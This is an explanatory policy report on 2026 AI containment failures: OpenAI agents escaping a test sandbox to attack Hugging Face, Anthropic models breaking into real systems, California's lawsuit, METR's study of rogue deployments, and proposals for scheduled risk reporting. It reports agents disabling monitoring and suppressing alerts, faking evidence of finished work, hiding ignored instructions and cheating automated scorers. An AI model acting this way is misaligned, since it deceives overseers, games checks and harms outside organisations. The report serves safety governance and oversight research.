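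Tests of this kind can be more dangerous than ordinary use. To find the most a model can do, evaluators remove safeguards, set extremely hard tasks and let many copies run for days. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

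Anthropic's review of its evaluations gives a rough idea of how often such tests go wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had checked 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. According to TechSpot, the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 similar tests a quarter would expect about four such runs every quarter. This is only an illustration because the runs were not all alike, but more testing means more break-ins if containment stays the same.

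The comparison also shows that containment can fail in different ways:

- At OpenAI, the agents defeated the isolation themselves, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.
- In Anthropic's three cases, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had connected it. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.
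- In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

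The failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased and released models. They had the test conditions in common more than the models' release status. Using outside testers is not automatically safer, since two of the failures occurred in tests that outside organisations ran or hosted.

Skipping the tests would not be safer. OpenAI's agents had begun sending unauthorised messages in training two months before the attack, so without ExploitGym the company would still have had a model that behaved this way and would have known less about its abilities. But any rule that requires earlier or more frequent testing should also set conditions for the tests, such as isolation, live monitoring and someone with authority to stop a run.

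OpenAI's monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate somewhat overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had improved it with knowledge of the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

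Even good monitoring can fail. In October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

OpenAI probably had no duty under state AI safety law to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought the incident would not qualify under the New York or Illinois laws either, and said the bar was so high that "almost nothing qualifies".

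It makes sense to exclude evaluations because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a regulator would learn little from a report each time a model misbehaved in a closed environment. That reason no longer applies once the model's actions reach somebody else's computers. Ending the exclusion at that point would have made the Hugging Face attack and the GitHub posting reportable, without requiring reports on ordinary tests. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished.

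Without a duty to report, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose or on what they can find themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that outside researchers found. In early September, they reported about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

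### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general had other powers. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

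The suit, which relies on general law, alleges that OpenAI breached the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

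Neither claim depends on whether or when OpenAI released a model. At a press conference, Bonta said companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", whether the thing is a car or a toy. METR uses the same examples to explain release-based testing, but Bonta applied the duty to building and testing products as well as selling them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his claim that the problem is common, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of poor oversight. OpenAI admits that it left its monitors off and should have responded earlier to some of the warnings.

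California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 together, about the value of the free computing that METR used in its six-day investigation. A court might count violations differently, but the order to change practices would probably matter far more to the company. No court has ruled on the claims.

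The state alleges that, during the investigation, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents under test in more than 80 cases. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state says OpenAI has provided little other information and has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

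## METR's assessment of AI agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The four companies had agreed earlier in 2026 to answer detailed questions from METR about their internal models.

A system card evaluates one model at its release, but METR's report evaluates companies over four weeks. METR wanted to know what the agents inside each company could get away with during that time, whether or not the company ever sold the models behind them. As 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out, tests of a model can show what it is able and inclined to do, but its chances of doing harm undetected also depend on how the company has set up its systems, so the same model could do much more damage in one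 company than in another.

### How METR gathered the evidence

The pilot had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer.
2. Each company answered a questionnaire about non-public facts, such as what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
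4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk of METR, describes the questionnaire's weaknesses in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance. It could ask whether a company's models were built to reason in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said they were not. But it could not ask for a detailed description of a company's training process, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without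 the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the companies had made their redactions, METR could talk to a wider range of people, who raised many new considerations. The secrecy therefore probably made the analysis worse as well as harder to check.

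The process was also slow. METR published its report nine weeks after the assessment period ended. Although the assessment was not tied to a model release, the report came out six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the company's staff had received during the assessment period. 80,000 Hours notes that METR does not say whether it tested that model. At OpenAI, an agent in training left the first known unauthorised note for other agents a week before METR's report came out.

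### Means, motive and opportunity

METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An agent might start one, for example, to get more computing power for a task than its user had allowed. METR organised its evidence around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

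| | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and companies' accounts of how they use agents |
| Motive | Might agents attempt harmful actions? | Past incidents, the incentives that training creates, and companies' own adversarial tests |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Companies' accounts of their monitoring, tests of models without written reasoning, and David Rein's three weeks inside Anthropic |

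A rogue deployment requires all three. 80,000 Hours points out that until 2026, people could argue that agents were too unreliable to manage one, whatever their motives. That argument is weaker now that agents are more capable, so safety depends more on their motives and on the companies' safeguards.

**Means.** Agents were very capable at tasks where they could easily check their progress, such as finding software vulnerabilities or making code run faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. For example, the MirrorCode benchmark requires agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they could complete tasks that would take a person weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, even ones that would take a professional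 10 or 20 hours.

The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. Agents could also fail badly at open-ended work unrelated to security. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had \$5,000, four days and internet access to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs.

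**Motive.** METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deceived people, knowingly exceeded their instructions, or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter. Some came from system cards and private company reports, and others from METR's own tests:

- An agent faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished its task.
- An agent that had accidentally seen the right answer widened its margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.
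- An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to hide this, as Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* recounts.
- Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a specified model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, and found a free model online instead.

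The 44 incidents show what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. A company that monitors its agents well may also have more incidents to report than one that hardly monitors them.

METR's tests better show how often agents cheat. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, a figure METR describes as a minimum. An evaluator who took these successes at face value would therefore have counted too many. The rate depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough.

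80,000 Hours attributes this behaviour to training, which rewards a model for appearing to have solved a problem and so reinforces any cheating that goes unnoticed. An agent with limited computing power then has a reason to seek more. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive it found was less ambitious than the scheming that Stix and colleagues describe, but it would be enough for a small rogue deployment. METR later found a similar motive at OpenAI, where most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past an automated scorer.

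**Opportunity.** Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees. Secure AI Now adds that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and had gaps. More encouragingly, METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, and that people and monitoring software could read this reasoning.

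METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

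The more reassuring half of this conclusion applies only if the company is investigating. In July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network for six days before an alert flagged the activity. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so the incident does not clearly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. Still, it is a reason not to rely on companies to notice quickly when they have something to investigate.

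### How much control the companies had

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Companies still had this right in some later work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any of it, but did neither.

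METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details that the report does not mention as redacted.

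The more serious weakness is that a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn silently. Suppose ten companies took part, four had serious problems, and two of those four left. The public report would show problems at two companies out of eight, or 25%, when the true figure was 40%. METR's findings about the companies that stayed would still be sound, but readers couldn't safely extend them to the rest of the industry.

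METR softened the report in other ways to protect its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, which is close to ordinary editorial caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This makes the report much less useful to a regulator, who would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards. But METR might not have persuaded four competitors to take part if it had planned to rank them.

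METR depends on the companies mainly for access. It accepts free computing from AI companies but no other funding, and it raised commitments of about \$71 million in the six months to August 2026. Even with that funding, it can't get access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Secure AI Now wants Congress to require what METR had to ask for. A law could stop companies from withdrawing silently and give evaluators a right of access, but it would still have to specify which trade secrets a company may keep out of the public version.

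### Whether METR has repeated the assessment

METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. By 5 December, it had not published a second report on the four companies, though it may have one under way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one later exercise of this kind, the study of acceleration at Anthropic alone, which ran from August to October. METR has also done narrower work at single companies. Its *Updates* include a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research.

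Staffing may be part of the reason. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Deeper work at one company, such as that of the team METR has had inside Anthropic since October, also takes up people who could be studying the others.

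METR's new proposal for such assessments has three parts. One examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. Another assesses whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The last measures how much AI is speeding up research, a topic that was not one of the pilot's three headings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. These terms would address several of the pilot's weaknesses.

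METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically but has carried it out only once so far. Nearly nine months after the assessment period ended, the public has no comparable update on agents inside Google or Meta, although METR expected the risk to grow within months.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could make such assessments compulsory, but it would have to define which companies it covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers themselves, and not mainly to particular models or uses. This issue is separate from the one METR's pilot addressed, because a law could cover companies according to their size and still require tests only at release.

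Their first argument is that thresholds based on models go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The same month, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

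Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or to repeat part of a failed training run. They also ask what should happen when a covered model helps discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Regulators could answer these questions, but companies would have an incentive to exploit the answers.

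A law could instead apply once a model shows dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those properties, much as a release test gives them a reason not to release a model.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe. Two of the company's models might each pass their own tests but be dangerous together, for example if one is a capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a weaker model that has it.

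Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law largely regulates banks as firms, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one by one, because what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory usually doesn't make it more dangerous. The comparison with banks works well for internal models, whose permissions and monitoring the company can change at any time, but less well for models with published weights, which the developer no longer controls.

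Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. Developers might also have to report, between those dates, any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. A company couldn't avoid reporting by calling a new system an update or by never releasing it.

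### Which companies a law would cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than \$1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Such a rule would exempt small start-ups but could cover a large developer with no products or revenue. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so METR's four participants made up between 40% and 80% of the group.

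A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spent \$400 million would all be below the threshold, although together they spent \$1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields, such as banking, where the law has tests for whether companies are under common control. With so few frontier developers, an attempt to evade the rule would also be fairly obvious.

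Deciding which spending counts may be harder. The sample definition covers work whose express or foreseeable aim is a model with broad abilities at or above the level of typical human cognition, so a company with many AI projects would have some room to argue about which ones qualify. The part about planned spending also relies on the company's own forecasts, but without it a fast-growing developer could go uncovered for most of a year.

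Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend much less. If the cost of developing a model with a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost \$1 billion would cost about \$111 million two years later, and a company far below the threshold could build it. They admit they don't have a very good answer, but argue that the companies with the most powerful models would still need rules of their own.

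A law could instead cover every activity of any developer that has trained at least one model above a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some of the problems of measuring computation. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 similarly combines a computing threshold with the company's revenue or research spending.

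The gap in coverage matters most for misuse, because a terrorist could use a small company's model if it was capable enough. It matters less for rogue deployments, the risk METR studied, because they need computers to run on, and an agent inside a small company could usually reach far fewer computers than one inside Google or OpenAI.

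## Reporting on a schedule: Greenblatt's proposal and company practice

METR and the four companies have no obligation to repeat their early 2026 assessment. As an alternative to release-based duties, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that developers themselves report on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have released a model or invited in an evaluator.

Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter. He would also accept a rule that lets a company launch a model and publish the safety information within a set time afterwards, such as a month. Under either rule, staff who need another week to finish an analysis can take it without delaying a launch.

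A deadline counted from release never arrives for a model that is only used internally. Greenblatt would therefore also require companies to disclose an unreleased model in their next quarterly report if it is clearly more capable than anything they have released and staff have used it for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, lawmakers could apply this requirement only above an absolute level of capability, if they trusted how companies measured it. They could also let companies delay publication, so that reports would be less likely to reveal upcoming products. Greenblatt thinks a delay of a few months is probably acceptable unless AI progress has become much faster.

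He also considers requiring disclosure soon after a model crosses a risk threshold, but finds companies' current thresholds too coarse and thinks it would be hard to set finer ones in advance. If a rule applied only to models far ahead of the public ones, companies could stretch the definition of "far ahead".

Greenblatt is most concerned about such large gaps, for example an internal model more than a year ahead at the 2025 rate of progress. On Anthropic's earlier trend, its models improved by about 13.6 points a year on AECI, the company's capability index, so the average gap of 5 points between its internal and public models is well short of a year's progress. But METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times the earlier one. At that pace, a company that stopped releasing better models would open a 13.6-point gap in a little over six months.

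### An earlier model as evidence about a later one

The weakness of a schedule is that staff can start using a dangerous model the day after a report, three months before the next one is due. Greenblatt accepts this, and notes that between reports a company has to infer how safe its newest model is from its findings on the last model it assessed. The inference is reasonable if capabilities rise slowly and smoothly, and if the safeguards are stronger than today's models require, a margin called the safety buffer. Greenblatt wants safeguards to suffice for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally the next six.

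Release-based rules often depend on the same inference. Under version 2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the evaluations that determined how much security a model needed were due only before release, although someone could have stolen the model as soon as training produced it. Until those evaluations were done, the company relied on security it had chosen based on earlier models' results.

A company could also include a six-month projection in each scheduled report, like the one METR made for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

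### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a company publishes a report every $T$ months, and each report describes the company as it was $L$ months before publication. Just before the next report appears, the newest published evidence is $T+L$ months old. If models are improving at $r$ times the old pace, the safeguards have to cover

$$B = r(T+L)$$

months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, three months bring what once took 5.7. The lag adds to this, and a month is a realistic figure for it, because Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days. The table also converts the buffer into AECI points, using the old trend of 13.6 points a year.

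| Reporting rule | Oldest the evidence gets | Buffer at the old pace | Buffer at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, no lag | 3 months | 3.4 points | 5.7 months of old progress, or 6.5 points |
| Every 3 months, one-month lag | 4 months | 4.5 points | 7.6 months of old progress, or 8.6 points |
| Every 6 months, one-month lag | 7 months | 7.9 points | 13.3 months of old progress, or 15.1 points |

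Greenblatt's ideal buffer of six calendar months would cover quarterly reporting with a month's lag, but not six-monthly reporting with the same lag. The buffer also becomes harder to build as progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old pace, safeguards that will last six months have to handle the equivalent of 11.4 months of progress at the old pace. Safeguards designed to last six months at the old pace would last only 3.2 months, so a company with a month's lag would have to report about every nine weeks.

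These figures depend heavily on METR's estimate. At 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, which METR also thought possible, quarterly reports with a month's lag would need buffers equal to 5.2 or 12 months of progress at the old pace.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but Mythos Preview's lead of about 6.5 points over Opus 4.6 was as much as a quarter's progress at the faster pace. A careful company would therefore increase $B$ by the largest sudden jump it thought plausible.

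Some changes would use up the buffer without moving the index. For example, if a company's safeguards depended on people reading its models' reasoning, a new model that reasoned in an unreadable form could make those safeguards ineffective even if its scores were no higher.

If progress became several times faster again, no company could realistically build safeguards that far ahead. Greenblatt proposes reporting more often. But if progress were five times as fast as before, even monthly reports with a one-week lag would need a buffer equal to about six months of progress at the old pace.

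### What a quarterly date would catch

Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. If reports describe the company on one day in every 91, and internal use begins at a random point in the quarter, the chance that a reporting day falls within a 42-day period is about 46%. This period included 31 March, so a report describing the company on that date would have covered the model. If the quarters had ended in January and April instead, no reporting day would have fallen within the period.

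Greenblatt's condition that staff must have used the model for some time lowers the chance further. With an internal period of $d$ days, a minimum of $w$ days and a quarter of $Q$ days, the chance is

$$P = \frac{d-w}{Q},$$

as long as $d-w$ is between zero and $Q$. A minimum of 30 days would give 12/91, or about 13%. This matters less for a model that the company soon releases with a full system card, because the public then learns about it anyway. A model that the company never releases will eventually appear in a quarterly report, if staff keep using it and it is far enough ahead of the public ones.

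A single reporting date also lets a company time a model's internal deployment to delay disclosure. If it gave staff a new model the day after the date that a report describes, the public would not read about the model for four months with quarterly reports and a month's lag, or for seven months with six-monthly reports. A simple remedy is to require each report to cover every model that staff used during the period, even briefly. Mythos Preview would then certainly have appeared in a report, though possibly after its announcement.

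### From retesting rules to risk reports

Anthropic tried a quarterly schedule before Greenblatt's proposal, but for testing rather than public reports. The first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. It also called for a buffer: tests should show that a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous threshold. If the model was retested after every fourfold increase, it would still be a 1.5-fold increase away from the threshold when the next test was due.

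In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough tests and better methods.

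This is evidence against the idea that a schedule prevents rushed work. Three months was too short for the tests Anthropic wanted to run, even though no launch depended on them. But the delay also supports Greenblatt's proposal, because staff used the three extra days to get better performance out of the model, which made the evaluations more informative. A launch deadline might not have allowed the delay.

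In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Later that month, it rewrote the whole policy.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, combines three triggers:

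- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes its models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days earlier.
- When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks.
- Within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of that one too.

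This resembles Greenblatt's proposal, and the last rule can work faster than quarterly reporting. However, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its own determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. Anthropic must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also review decisions to deploy riskier models internally between reports, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by choosing a convenient date.

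The rule for internal models does not cover chemical and biological weapons, so a helpful-only model that gave employees much better help with a pathogen would not by itself require an early report.

Anthropic introduced the 30-day lag in July. It said it wanted its risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, without staff having to incorporate very recent events at short notice. Greenblatt makes the same argument against rushing, but under the formula above, the extra month adds 1.9 months of old progress to the buffer.

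Version 3 also sets firmer dates for the reports than for safeguard improvements. Anthropic lists planned improvements in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the company calls these goals ambitious but achievable and says missing them would reflect poorly on it, but does not treat them as hard commitments. A regular report can therefore show that the buffer is shrinking without requiring anyone to restore it.

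OpenAI and Google DeepMind also address internal risks in their frameworks. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards that hold up against malicious insiders and misaligned models. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of protections for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. These passages describe protections but don't set a date for the next report. In METR's comparison of December 2025, both companies' triggers depended on the arrival of a particular model, so a gradual change in how staff used an old model would not set them off.

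### What Anthropic's second report disclosed

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, close to the six-month limit. In between, it issued a separate risk update on Mythos Preview. In the August report, which describes the company as of 15 July, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic would therefore never have had to publish a system card for it. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

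The report also disclosed a failure unrelated to any new model. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap still existed when Anthropic published its February report, so regular reporting doesn't guarantee that a company will find its mistakes quickly. But a company that must describe its safeguards every few months has a reason to check whether they are switched on.

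Anthropic's risk report runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but came to value them, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, including some alarming mistakes. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. thezvi still found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks off its list of main threats, which covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

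The most important omission for the buffer is an assessment of future models. thezvi notes that the misalignment assessment covers only present models, including how they could make later models misaligned. Anthropic wants its reports to stay applicable for months, but readers have to extrapolate to judge whether the safeguards would still suffice in December.

The evidence is older still by the time an outside review is published. Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after the date that the report describes. At 1.9 times the old pace, 97 days brings about as much progress as six months did before. During those 97 days, Anthropic finished training Model 3, and perhaps Model 4. The review was also fairly lightweight. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and expects different terms for future work.

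Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request one, but thezvi reports that it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers can still improve a report after publication. After studying the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review.

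### What a company would measure between releases

A schedule fixes when a company reports, but the company and its regulator also need measures that they can compare from one report to the next. Delaney and colleagues, whose guide appeared in April 2026, group theirs by means, motive and opportunity, as METR did in its assessment of the four companies. Charnock and colleagues use the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their lists overlap a good deal, and a combined version might look like this:

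| Subject | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| General ability | Scores on hard benchmarks or a capability index, for the best internal and the best public model |
| Automated research | Share of engineering tasks in the company's own code that a model can solve; yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance; spending on running AI compared with researchers' salaries |
| Concealment | How much of a model's reasoning people can read; whether it can hide information in ordinary-looking text |
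| Behaviour | Results of tests that tempt a model to misbehave; misbehaviour in real internal work |
| Use | Tasks that models perform; how long they run without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Which monitors are running; how often testers get past them; how many employees have access |

Delaney and colleagues would apply the same three headings to people. A company would report how much more an employee could do with an internal model than with a public one, how it vets staff, and who has access. They want the company to submit this part to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a description of the controls would help a malicious insider get around them.

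Charnock and colleagues recognise that all this may be too much at once. They would start with four questions: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones in relevant fields, what safeguards it uses, and what share of the changes to its training process human experts review. A company can answer all four in a few pages without giving away trade secrets.

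They propose a new report after any significant change in internal use, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a standalone document to a section in a system card, since a system card could leave out internal work that did not contribute to the released model. But they concede that significant changes may be frequent, and that companies might then rush their reports or get them wrong. Delaney and colleagues reduce the burden by letting the depth of a report depend on how much the risk has grown. After a quarter in which risk had grown little, a company could mostly reaffirm its previous argument and reuse expensive tests that were still valid.

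The measures don't all need the same interval. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a company's own auditors should check its controls. Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date quickly, because people find new ways around its safeguards. Monitoring systems change more slowly, and arrangements such as who may approve a deployment change slowest. Annual audits suit the slowest-changing controls, while automated checks can run continuously.

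They reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents, because each audit takes up the time of the safety and engineering staff who answer questions. Too many audits can produce what they call "assurance fatigue". A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. A review started when staff received Mythos Preview would have finished at about the time of the announcement or later.

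### How the measures can mislead

A benchmark stops being useful as a trigger for reporting once models get nearly everything right. Suppose a company must report whenever its best score on a coding test rises by five percentage points. After a model scores 96%, the rule can never apply again, even if later models are far more capable.

Anthropic has already run out of informative tests in some areas. Most of its autonomy evaluations were saturated by February, so it based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR. In August it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the report, as quoted by Axios.

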